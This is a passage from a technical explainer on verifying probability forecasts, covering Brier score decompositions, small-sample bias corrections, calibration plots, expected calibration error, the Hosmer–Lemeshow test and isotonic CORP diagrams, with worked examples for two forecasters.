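Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, analysed a statistical model's forecasts for 384 Champions League matches. The Brier score was 0.1849 for both home wins and draws. But draws were rarer, so the null model scored 0.1875 for them, against 0.2458 for home wins. The scaled score was therefore 24.8% for home wins and 1.4% for draws. The model predicted home wins fairly well but had almost no ability to predict draws.

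The null model has an unfair advantage because it uses an event rate that nobody knew in advance. It rained on three of the ten occasions in Brier's example, so always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. A forecaster relying on past weather records might have forecast 20% every time and scored 0.22.

A constant forecast can be too easy to beat. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with whatever one would otherwise use, including obvious trends. He scored forecasts of average European summer temperatures with a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts beat the long-run distribution of temperatures by about 36%, but a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature by only 23%.

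Other rescalings can make a proper score improper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduces the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. The institute argues that the index is strictly proper because it always moves in the opposite direction to the Brier score. This does not follow, because the expected value of a square root is not generally the square root of the expected value. On a single question, the index is 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58% by forecasting 70%, but an index of 70% by forecasting 100%. Over many questions, the average squared difference varies little by chance, so honest forecasts are close to optimal.

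### When unequal forecasts share a group

Murphy's formula assumes that everyone in a group has the same forecast. Most models give almost every case a different prediction, so researchers usually sort predictions into ranges and use each range's average as P_k. With these averages, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived the terms that are missing when forecasts within a group differ. Within a group, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the difference. If all forecasts in the group are equal, that variance is just the variance of the outcomes. Otherwise, it also includes the variance of the forecasts minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. The covariance measures the extent to which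 higher forecasts within the group go with more events.

Suppose we merge the 10% and 30% forecasts of A and B into one group and the 70% and 90% forecasts into another, and leave the 50% forecasts on their own.

| | A: five groups | A: three groups | B: five groups | B: three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0130 | 0.0125 | 0.0078 | 0.0013 |
| Resolution | 0.0290 | 0.0245 | 0.0926 | 0.0925 |
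| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Sum of the three terms | 0.2340 | 0.2380 | 0.1652 | 0.1588 |
| Forecast variance within groups | 0 | +0.0080 | 0 | +0.0080 |
| Twice the covariance within groups | 0 | −0.0120 | 0 | −0.0016 |
| Brier score | 0.2340 | 0.2340 | 0.1652 | 0.1652 |

Merging the groups hardly affects A's reliability term but removes most of B's. B's predictions are too low at 10% and too high at 30%, so the errors mostly cancel in the merged group, which has an average forecast of 20% and an event rate of 16%.

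Stephenson and colleagues tested the effect of grouping on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few groups, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19. The sum is not always too high, since B's three terms add up to less than B's score, but the researchers did not know this.

The extra terms can be included in a three-part formula in two ways. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, because a one-to-one recalibration cannot easily remove them. Siegert's method, which subtracts one score from another, effectively puts them into reliability. With three groups, B's reliability term is then 0.0077, close to its value with five groups, though A's falls to 0.0085. With either method, researchers still have to choose the groups, and this choice can change the result. Foulley's reliability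 term for home wins was 0.0030 with one way of grouping and 0.0116 with another.

### The covariance form

The psychologist Frank Yates published a decomposition in 1982 that needs no groups. It uses the variance of the forecasts, the variance of the outcomes, the covariance between the two, and the difference between the average forecast and the event rate:

Brier score = Var(p) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(p, y) + (average p − r)²

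For A this is 0.08 + 0.25 − 0.096 + 0 = 0.234, and for B it is 0.08 + 0.25 − 0.165 + 0 = 0.165. The forecasters use the same five values equally often, so only the covariance differs. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the outcomes gives the gap between the average forecast for cases with the event and the average for cases without it. These averages were 59.6% and 40.4% for A, and 66.5% and 33.5% for B.

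A reader might conclude from the formula that forecasters should keep the variance of their forecasts low. Yates saw the difficulty with this. The variance is lowest when every forecast is the same, and then the covariance is 0 as well. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rewrites the formula so that no term can be negative. With s for standard deviation, the square root of the variance, it becomes

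Brier score = (s_p − s_y)² + 2(s_p s_y − Cov(p, y)) + (average p − r)².

The Brier score is 0 only if the forecasts have the same mean and variance as the outcomes and correlate perfectly with them. Hebling Vieira calls this the optimal forecast, but only someone who knew every outcome in advance could make it. For anyone else, matching the variance of the outcomes is a bad goal. Forecaster A's variance term, (s_p − s_y)², is 0.047. Replacing A's predictions with the actual event rates makes them perfectly calibrated and improves the Brier score from 0.234 to 0.221, but it also makes them less spread out, so the variance term more than doubles, to 0.109. Murphy's decomposition is more useful for judging calibration.

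### Small samples distort the terms

Chance can raise the reliability term even when a forecaster is perfect. Suppose a forecaster uses A's five values equally often and always predicts the true risk. If ten cases have a 10% risk, the event may well happen in none of them or in two. Either way, the squared gap between the forecast and the event rate is 0.01. Squares are never negative, so the gaps in different groups cannot cancel.

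The observed event rate in a group of n_k cases has a variance of P_k(1 − P_k)/n_k. Multiplying by the group's weight, n_k/N, gives P_k(1 − P_k)/N. For perfectly calibrated forecasts, the expected reliability term is the sum of these over the five groups, (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09)/N = 0.85/N. This is a negligible 0.00085 with 1,000 cases, but with 50 cases it is 0.017, which is larger than forecaster A's 0.013, even though A's forecasts were wrong at four of the five levels.

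Chance differences between the groups also inflate the estimate of resolution, by 0.68/N on average in this example. The estimate of uncertainty is too low by 0.17/N.

| | True value | Average estimate, N = 1,000 | Average estimate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0170 |
| Resolution | 0.0800 | 0.0807 | 0.0936 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2498 | 0.2466 |
| Brier score | 0.1700 | 0.1700 | 0.1700 |

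The errors cancel in the total, so the Brier score is right on average. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the decomposition makes the benefit of recalibration look too large. In the example with 50 cases, replacing each forecast with its group's event rate would seem to improve the score from 0.170 to 0.153, although the original forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

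More groups make the problem worse. If every case has its own forecast and forms its own group, each event rate is 0% or 100%. Resolution then equals uncertainty, its highest possible value, and reliability equals the whole Brier score, so neither term is informative. For the logarithmic score, which averages −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, the distortion depends mainly on the number of groups K. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026), reliability is too high by K/(2N) and resolution by (K − 1)/(2N).

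Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard decomposition overestimates reliability and underestimates uncertainty, while its estimate of resolution can be too high or too low. Resolution can be underestimated when forecasts are nearly perfect. If a forecaster is always right, the estimates of resolution and uncertainty are equal, so both are too low by the same amount on average.

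Ferro and Fricker proved that no decomposition can be completely unbiased, but they proposed one with smaller biases. It estimates from each group's event rate how much chance adds to the reliability term, and subtracts that amount:

corrected reliability = reliability − (1/N) Σ n_k r_k(1 − r_k)/(n_k − 1)

Resolution and uncertainty have matching corrections, so the total stays the same. Forecaster A's reliability term falls from 0.0130 to 0.0119, so nearly all of it reflects real miscalibration. The formula does not work for a group with one case, because n_k − 1 is 0.

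An example in the manual for Stata's *brier* command shows why the correction matters. It sorts a local pundit's forecasts for 20 basketball games into five groups, and the reported figures imply a reliability term of 0.046. With about four games in each group, chance alone would produce a term of 0.04 to 0.05, so this value is no evidence that the pundit was miscalibrated.

A corrected term can still be far from the truth in any one sample. For the perfect forecaster with 50 cases, the standard deviation of the uncorrected reliability term is about 0.011, so values near 0.03 are not unusual. Approximate formulas give the sampling variance of all three terms, with and without the correction, based on how chance variation in the number of events in each group affects them. The corrected estimates are closer to the truth on average but vary more from sample to sample.

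The white blood cell experiment compared phases with 100 to 120 judgements per person, few enough for this inflation to matter. But all three groups made the same number of judgements, so the inflation is unlikely to explain why only one group improved.

### Misreadings of the score

Hoessly simulated predictions to test five common beliefs about the Brier score. He drew true risks from a chosen distribution and scored predictions that either matched those risks or were wrong by a known amount. Some distributions were simple mathematical ones, and others came from models of smoking and osteoporosis fitted to an American health survey, in which 26.3% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis.

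A Brier score of 0 requires every prediction to be 0% or 100% and correct, so even a model that predicts the true risks exactly will usually score above 0. When true risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.167, and with 1,000 cases the middle 95% of scores ran from 0.154 to 0.179. When more of the true risks were near 50%, the median was 0.200. Hoessly suggests that a score of 0 in medical data is more likely to indicate an error than a perfect model.

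A lower Brier score doesn't always mean a better model, because even a bad model can get a low score when the outcome is rare. Perfect predictions of smoking had a median score of 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis, which is rarer, had a median of 0.064, even though they were all 10 percentage points too high and gave an average risk of about 17% for a condition that 7% of people had.

Even when two datasets have the same event rate, the one with the lower Brier score may have the worse predictions. When true risks were spread evenly, predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179. When true risks were closer to 50%, perfect predictions scored 0.200. About half the cases had the event in each setting, so the null model scored about 0.25 in both. The scaled score would therefore also favour the flawed predictions, by about 28% to 20%.

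Hoessly also tested whether a low score implies good calibration. He started with evenly spread true risks and made two sets of predictions, one by raising every risk by 10 percentage points and the other by moving each risk up or down by 10 points at random. Both sets scored 0.176. But the raised predictions averaged 9.5 points above the event rate, while the average of the randomly moved ones equaled it, a difference that matters to a hospital deciding how many patients to treat.

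Even predictions that match the true risks can have a Brier score close to the null model's. For osteoporosis, they lowered the score by only 0.011, from about 0.065 to 0.054, which is a scaled score of about 17%. For smoking, they lowered it by 0.026, a scaled score of about 13%. No predictions could do better with those true risks. Some readers would still reject both models, because they take a small improvement over the null model as a sign that a model is useless or expect a good model's scaled score to be near 100%.

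Predictions that match the true risks exactly can still score worse than the null model. This happened in 6% of 5,000 simulations with 300 cases and true risks between 0% and 20%, and in 3% when the true risks were between 30% and 70%. The null model uses the event rate in the sample, and with few cases that can outweigh the advantage of using the true risks. Hoessly cites a review in which a quarter of prediction studies had at most 353 cases, so noise on this scale is common in published work.

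### Comparing forecasters on the same cases

All these problems arise because the score contains q(1 − q), which depends on the cases and not on the forecaster. If two forecasters predict the same cases, this term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the expected difference for a case is (p_A − q)² − (p_B − q)². The forecaster with the lower expected Brier score is therefore the one whose predictions have the smaller average squared distance from the true risks, even though nobody can observe those risks.

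Testing both models on the same cases also greatly reduces noise. Suppose everyone's true risk is 20%, and one model predicts 20% while another predicts 30%. The first model's expected score is better by 0.01. Its score on a single case is 0.04 or 0.64, depending on the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The difference between the two models' scores on that case is −0.05 or +0.15, with a standard deviation of only 0.08. With about 250 shared cases, the expected advantage would be twice its standard error. If the models were tested on different cases, each would need about 3,300.

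*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies this method to language models' forecasts on prediction-market questions. It calculates the average difference in squared error between two models, then recalculates it on 10,000 random resamples of the questions to get a 95% confidence interval. The comparison includes only questions that both models answered. Unreadable answers did not occur at random, so replacing them with 50% or a model's average forecast would have biased the result.

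A difference in Brier score between two models can be due to chance, especially if they make similar predictions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) examines the same problem in forecasting tournaments, where it can be hard to tell whether rankings reflect luck or skill.

Even a real difference in Brier score may not match what a user cares about. Hoessly gives the example of an event with a true risk of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.100 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the 0% forecast gets the lower, better score. A doctor deciding whether to test for a dangerous disease would probably prefer the 25% forecast. It would also get the better logarithmic score, because that score's penalty is infinite when an event happens after a forecast of 0%.

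A lower Brier score on the same cases is not evidence of better calibration. Even if perfectly recalibrated, forecaster A would still have a higher score than the miscalibrated forecaster B.

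## Decile plots, smoothed curves and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

A calibration plot shows at which predicted risks a forecaster's errors occur, which the calibration slope and the Brier score can't show because each is a single number. The plot has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed event rate on the vertical axis, so the points of a well-calibrated forecaster lie along the diagonal. Weather forecasters call it a reliability diagram.

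### Drawing and reading a decile plot

A decile plot pools cases with similar predictions into ten groups of equal size:

1. Sort the validation cases from the lowest predicted risk to the highest.
2. Cut the list into ten equal groups. With 1,000 cases, the first group holds the 100 lowest predictions.
3. For each group, average the predicted risks and divide the number of events by the number of cases.
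4. Plot one point per group, with the average prediction across and the event rate up, and draw the diagonal for comparison.

A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than predicted in that group. If all the points lie above it, the predicted risks were too low throughout, and if all the points lie below it, they were too high. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, predicted risks that were too low, with a plot almost entirely above the diagonal.

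An overfitted model typically has points above the diagonal at low risks and below it at high risks, so the points form a flatter line than the diagonal. A model whose predictions are too close to the average risk gives a steeper line. The CalibrationCurves documentation on CRAN shows both shapes and notes that the steep one is less common.

Forecaster A's plot has the flat shape, with event rates rising only from 25% to 75% while the predictions rise from 10% to 90%. Forecaster B's points are above the diagonal at 10%, below it at 30%, on it at 50%, above it at 70% and below it at 90%. This zigzag is obvious on the plot, even though B's calibration slope was 1.00.

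### How far chance can move a point

The standard error of an event rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the true rate and n is the number of cases in the group. About 95% of observed rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. A validation set of 200 cases has 20 in each tenth. If the true rate in a group is 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/20) = 0.089, so the plotted point can be 17 percentage points too high or too low by chance. About 96% of the time, such a group will have between one and seven events, an observed rate of 5% to 35%.

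With 200 cases in each group, the margin shrinks to about 5.5 points. Halving the error always takes four times as many cases.

A decile plot also has ten points, any of which can look wrong by chance. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the probability that all ten points fall within their own 95% ranges is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so about two in five plots will have at least one point that looks wrong. Without error bars, readers can't tell such a point from a real problem.

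### What a group's average hides

Suppose the top decile of predicted risk contains 100 patients. The model gives 50 of them a risk of 40% and the other 50 a risk of 80%, and the event happens in 30 patients from each half. The average prediction and the event rate are both 60%, so the point lies on the diagonal, but every prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the 50 patients given a risk of 40% go untreated although their risk is 60%.

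Groups this wide are common when the predicted risks are skewed, as they are for rare events. For example, suppose the logits of the risks are normally distributed with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, which gives an event rate of about 3%. The median risks in the ten groups are then 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.1%, 1.6%, 2.1%, 2.8%, 4.0%, 6.0% and 11.6%, so nine of the ten points fall in the bottom left corner of the plot. With 1,000 cases, the last group runs from about 8% to more than 40%, so a treatment threshold of 10% or 20% would fall inside it.

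The alternative is groups of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. This spreads the points across the plot but leaves some with hardly any cases. With the same skewed risks and 1,000 cases, about 934 would be in the lowest group and 52 in the next. The remaining eight groups would contain about 15 cases in total.

A plot with equal-width groups can also be very sensitive to the number of groups. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups. The three plots looked drastically different, and the one with ten groups had a sharp spike at forecasts of about 25%.

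### The expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers often summarize a grouped plot by the expected calibration error, or ECE. This is the average absolute gap between each group's mean prediction and its event rate, weighted by group size. The reliability term of the Brier score squares the same gaps. Forecaster A's ECE is 10 points and B's is 7.2 points.

The result depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Merging the 10% forecasts with the 30% forecasts, and the 70% with the 90%, as in the previous section, leaves A's ECE at 10 points but lowers B's to 3.2.

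Although wide groups make the ECE too low, chance makes it too high, as it does the reliability term. For a perfect forecaster whose risks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the ECE would average about 7 points with 200 cases split into ten groups, roughly the same as B's real error. With 2,000 cases it would average 2.2 points in ten groups, but about 7 again in 100 groups.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) proved in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that this problem can persist however much data there is. If the groups become narrower as the data grow but the number of cases in each stays limited, the ECE of a perfect forecaster never reaches 0. They call this a "noise floor".

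Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in realistic conditions in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They started from ten sets of predictions by image-recognition networks, where the predicted event was that the network's answer was right. They fitted smooth curves to the networks' confidence and accuracy, then simulated new cases from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. Their version of the ECE is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

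Groups of equal size consistently gave less bias than groups of equal width. Many of the networks were nearly always very confident, so equal-width groups put most cases into the top group. The best number of groups increased with the number of cases. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because people use the measure to confirm good calibration.

The bias also affected which recalibration method looked best. Roelofs and her co-authors compared three methods on each of ten networks and estimated which was truly best. Choosing the method with the lowest ECE, calculated as usual with 15 equal-width groups, matched that estimate for only three networks. Using their own version of the ECE raised this to seven. Their version starts with two equal-sized groups and adds more as long as the event rates still rise from each group to the next. Another version, which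 uses a correction like Ferro and Fricker's, worked better for perfectly calibrated models. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* concludes that neither version is much better than the other.

Even the better versions need a lot of data. With fewer than 500 cases, Roelofs and her co-authors could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10%, and they needed more than 10,000 to detect an error of 2%.

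### How many groups

In theory, the number of groups should grow with the number of cases. Dimitriadis and his co-authors explain that, with m equal-sized groups and n cases, the variance of the estimated event rates is proportional to m/n, while the squared error from treating different risks as one is proportional to 1/m². The total is smallest when m grows in proportion to the cube root of n. If m equals the cube root, there would be 10 groups for 1,000 cases, 20 for 8,000 and 100 for a million. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports the same cube-root proposal for a squared version of the ECE, and proves that its bias vanishes only if the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of cases. Ten groups are therefore a sensible choice for about 1,000 cases but have no special merit for other sample sizes.

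The best number of groups can be much larger if the goal is to detect miscalibration rather than estimate its size. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) derives a formula for the maximum number of groups for forecasts of quantities such as temperature. When these forecasts are calibrated, the outcome falls below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, and likewise for the other percentiles. Kipnis simulated 5,000 forecasts whose errors changed direction in 50 cycles across the range. With few groups, the errors cancelled within each group, and with very many, each group held too few cases. The formula allowed at most 303 groups to keep the chances of a false alarm and a miss to a combined 10%. It does not cover yes-or-no events, but tests of those forecasts can also raise false alarms or miss miscalibration.

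Some newer methods estimate calibration error without grouping predictions. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a recalibration function with any standard classification algorithm and uses it to estimate the error on separate cases. If the error is the average absolute gap between predicted and actual risk, the function only needs to identify whether each prediction is too high or too low. Getting the direction wrong biases the estimate in proportion to the miscalibration at that point, so a mistake about a nearly correct prediction has little effect. However, the estimate depends on the choice of algorithm, much as older methods depend on the choice of groups.

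### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

In 1980 the statisticians David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow combined the gaps in a grouped table into a significance test. For group g, let O_g be the number of events, E_g the sum of the predicted risks, n_g the number of cases and p̄_g the average predicted risk. The statistic is

H = Σ (O_g − E_g)² / (n_g p̄_g(1 − p̄_g))

Each term in the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic H is the squared gap between a group's observed and expected events, divided by the variance in the number of events expected from chance alone. If the predictions are right, each term averages about 1 on new data, so H should be close to the number of groups.

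The p-value is the probability of getting a value of H at least as large as the one observed if the predictions were right. To find it, researchers compare H with a chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of independent squared chance errors. The number of squares in the sum is called the degrees of freedom. On validation data it equals the number of groups, so a test on tenths has 10 degrees of freedom.

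On development data the gaps are smaller, because fitting the model has already pulled the predictions towards those outcomes. Surjanovic and Loughin (2021) explain in *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials* that the exact theory gives a complicated mixture of chi-squared distributions. Hosmer and Lemeshow found in simulations that a single chi-squared distribution was a good approximation, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus 2, or 8 for ten groups.

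Software often uses 8 degrees of freedom even for external validation data, where 10 is correct. The tutorial *Prediction model* (Missing Data Solutions, 2021) runs the test in R on such data and gets H = 23.991, 8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.0023. With 10 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.0076, so the model still fails. But the 5% cut-off is 15.5 for 8 degrees of freedom and 18.3 for 10, so using 8 on validation data rejects a perfectly calibrated model about 11% of the time instead of 5%. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* describes an option that lets the user choose how many degrees of freedom to subtract from the number of groups.

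### The same errors pass or fail depending on the number of cases

The five predicted values of forecasters A and B serve as five groups, with 5 degrees of freedom and a 5% cut-off of 11.1.

| Predicted risk | A: O − E | A: term | B: O − E | B: term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +30 | 50.0 | +10 | 5.6 |
| 30% | +20 | 9.5 | −26 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −20 | 9.5 | +26 | 16.1 |
| 90% | −30 | 50.0 | −10 | 5.6 |
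| H | | 119.0 | | 43.3 |

Both forecasters fail by a wide margin. Suppose there are only 100 cases with the same event rates (ignoring that some counts would not be whole numbers). Each squared gap is then a hundredth as large and each variance a tenth as large, so each term shrinks to a tenth of its size. A scores 11.9, with a p-value of 0.04, and narrowly fails. B scores 4.3, with a p-value of 0.50, and passes comfortably, although it still predicts 30% where the event rate is 17%.

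In very large datasets, by contrast, the test can fail a model over a difference of half a percentage point, which hardly any doctor would care about. A group of 100,000 cases with a predicted risk of 20% and an event rate of 20.5% adds 15.6 to H, and two such groups are enough to fail a test on ten groups.

*Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*, by Connelly and Lalonde, describes a partial remedy proposed by Paul, Pennell and Lemeshow. The test uses ten groups for up to 1,000 cases. Between 1,000 and 25,000 cases, the number of groups rises with the square of the number of cases, within limits set by the number of events, to keep the test from becoming too sensitive. For 10,000 cases, the formula gives 802 groups if there are 4,000 events and 250 if there are 500. The test is not recommended for more than 25,000 cases.

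Connelly and Lalonde ran the Hosmer–Lemeshow test on random samples from more than a million customer records. Of 1,000 samples with 1,000 cases each, 6% failed the test with ten groups, close to the expected 5%. With 25,000 cases and more groups, they considered the p-values close to what a correct model would produce. But the median p-value was 0.25 rather than about 0.5, so the test may still have been detecting small errors in the model.

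### Group count and model size

H also depends on the group boundaries. With 500 cases, H for B is 21.7 on five groups (p = 0.0006) but 4.0 on the three merged groups (p = 0.26). Allison (2014), in *Alternatives to the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, warns that p-values can differ dramatically with the number of groups. They can also differ between software packages that use the same number of groups, because the packages assign cases to groups by slightly different rules.

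On development data, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can lose power as a model gains predictors. Surjanovic and Loughin simulated 500 cases from logistic regressions with 2 to 25 coefficients, fitted a model of the correct form and ran the test on ten groups, repeating this 10,000 times for each setting. When five or ten cases shared the same values of every predictor, the test rejected correct models less often as the number of coefficients grew, and the drop was sharper with ten cases than with five. Cases with nearly identical values had a similar effect. A test that rejects too few correct models also misses more incorrect ones, so a large model with the wrong form is more likely to pass.

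An earlier paper, *A Generalized Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test for a Family of Generalized Linear Models* (2020), found a steeper drop when it applied the same statistic to a model for counts. With 100 cases, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.050 to 0.001 as the number of parameters rose from 1 to 50. With 500 cases it fell only to 0.030. The paper's corrected test accounts for the correlations between the groups' gaps. Surjanovic and Loughin found that it kept close to the right false-alarm rate, though it can reject too many correct models when they are very large for the sample. In validation data, the number of predictors makes no difference to H because the predictions do not depend on the outcomes.

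Allison recommends the standardized Pearson test, which needs no groups. It divides each case's squared error by that case's expected variance, adds up the results and compares the total with its expected value. In simulations by Hosmer and Hjort with 500 cases, it detected a missing curved effect 86% of the time, against 80% for Hosmer–Lemeshow, and a missing interaction 68% of the time, against 40%. Hosmer–Lemeshow can fail to detect a missing interaction because cases with opposite errors can have the same predicted risk, so they fall in the same group and their errors cancel.

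Whether this counts as a weakness depends on the purpose of the test. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, point out that goodness-of-fit tests are meant to detect a wrong model form, not to check moderate calibration. A model that omits an interaction can still be moderately calibrated, in which case a calibration test should not reject it.

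*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) replaces the p-value with an e-value, a measure of evidence against the predictions that averages at most 1 if they are right. In that case, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20, so the paper uses 20 as the threshold for rejection.

Van Calster and his co-authors call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated for assessing calibration and regard a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the key tool. Neither the statistic H nor its p-value shows the direction or size of the errors, and people wrongly take a non-significant result in a small sample as proof of good calibration.

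### Smoothed curves and the integrated calibration index

A smoothed curve avoids sharp boundaries between groups. The most common method is loess, short for locally estimated scatterplot smoothing. To estimate the event rate at a predicted risk of 20%, it fits a simple line or curve to the cases with predictions near 20%, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and takes its height at 20%. It repeats this at other predicted risks. The user chooses the span, which is the share of cases that count as near.

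Restricted cubic splines are the main alternative. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* presents both methods as extensions of the recalibration regression that replace the straight line a + b · logit(p) with a smooth function of logit(p). A restricted cubic spline consists of cubic pieces that join smoothly at chosen points, called knots, and is linear beyond the outermost knots.

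The loess span and the spline knots affect a smoothed curve much as the number of groups affects a decile plot. A wide span would flatten B's zigzag, while a narrow one follows chance variation. Curves are also uncertain where there are few cases. In an example from the CalibrationCurves documentation with 500 simulated cases, the loess curve gives an event rate of 5.0% at a predicted risk of 0.6%, but the 95% confidence band runs from 0% to 17.7%.

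Even good smoothing methods are less accurate at the ends of the range of predicted risks. *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data* adapts loess to studies in which some patients are lost to follow-up before the ten-year prediction period ends. In simulations, the average curves were close to the true ones for models that were perfectly calibrated, overestimated risk or were overfitted. When the miscalibration was curved, the method did not fully recover it at the highest predicted risks, although the average error was only 0.4 percentage points.

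The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the smoothed counterpart of the ECE. It is the average, over all cases, of the absolute difference between the predicted risk and the height of the curve at that risk. The estimated calibration index averages the squared differences instead.

The ICI counts every case once, so it mostly reflects errors where most predictions lie. For a rare event, a large error among the few high-risk patients hardly changes it. The ICI also depends on which curve is used. A curve that passed through B's event rates would give B an ICI of 7.2 points, the same as its ECE on five groups. The straight-line recalibration curve would give B an ICI of 0, because that line coincides with the diagonal. A report of an ICI therefore needs to include the smoothing method and the plot.

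### Isotonic regression and the CORP diagram

Dimitriadis and his co-authors wanted a plot that requires no choices from the analyst. They assume only that the true event rate never falls as the predicted risk rises. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which computes this curve, is simple enough to do by hand.

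Suppose eight cases, sorted from lowest to highest predicted risk, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each case starts as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher event rate than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined rate. The second case (1) is followed by a 0, so they merge to 1/2. The next 0 is also lower, so all three merge to 1/3. The fifth and sixth cases merge to 1/2. The resulting rates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, which never fall as predicted risk rises. The data determine both the number of groups and their boundaries.

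Plotting these values against the original predictions gives a CORP diagram. One example uses a leading European weather centre's rain forecasts for Niamey. All forecasts between 17% and 38% had a recalibrated probability of 12.5%, and all those between 40% and 81% had one of 48%. Long flat steps like these mean the forecasts within them did not separate rainy days from dry ones.

The diagram can come with either of two 90% bands. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where the curve would usually lie if the forecasts were calibrated. A confidence band surrounds the curve and shows the likely true event rates. In simulations, both bands had roughly the right coverage or were slightly too wide. Dimitriadis and his co-authors also compared the error of the CORP curve with that of grouped plots, which used 5, 10 or 50 fixed groups, or equal-sized groups whose number grew with the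 sample size. CORP had the smallest error at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest with skewed forecasts that took many different values. The forecasts in all these simulations were calibrated, so the true event rate rose with the forecast, as the method assumes.

The assumption fails in the earlier example of a forecaster who says 10% where the event rate is 90% and 90% where it is 10%. Isotonic regression would merge everything into a flat line at 50%, making the forecasts look useless even though they reliably rank high and low risks in reverse.

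Isotonic regression is also unreliable at the ends. The cases below the first event always get 0%, and those above the last non-event always get 100%, even if the forecaster is perfect. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which deals with insurance pricing, describes the same overfitting for claims. If the policy with the lowest premium also has the smallest claim, the curve at that point equals that one claim. The guide still generally recommends isotonic regression over local regression for inspecting calibration, because isotonic regression has no settings to choose.

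*An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of steps in the isotonic curve for n yes-or-no outcomes is at most about 0.88 times n to the power 2/3. With 1,000 cases that is about 88 steps, compared with 300 under an earlier bound. The paper uses this limit to derive the first guarantee that isotonic recalibration brings the ECE on new cases towards 0 as the number of cases grows, for any distribution of the data. The guarantee is weak in practice, because a thousand times as many cases reduces the bound on the ECE by only slightly more than half. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because it gives every case its own value.

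### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend a plot that needs neither groups nor smoothing. It sorts the cases by predicted risk and shows the running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the number of cases. If the predictions are right, the line stays roughly flat. It climbs where the predicted risks were too low and falls where they were too high. The line's steepness over any stretch gives the average error there, but its height at a single point has no direct meaning.

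For the two forecasters, the running totals of events above or below expectation are as follows.

| After the cases predicted at | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +30 | +10 |
| 30% | +50 | −16 |
| 50% | +50 | −16 |
| 70% | +30 | +10 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

One summary of the plot is its largest distance from 0, which is 50 events for A and 16 for B, or 0.050 and 0.016 per case. Another is the distance between its highest and lowest points, which is 0.050 per case for A and 0.026 for B. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that these results are impossible to fudge because neither summary has a setting to adjust, whereas an analyst can change an ECE by choosing different groups.

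The largest distance also gives a significance test. Under perfect calibration, the final total has a standard deviation of √Σp(1 − p), which is 13.0 events here, and the largest distance averages about 1.25 standard deviations in a large sample. A's largest distance is 3.8 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. B's is 1.2 standard deviations, measured at the ends of the five groups, which looks typical of a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

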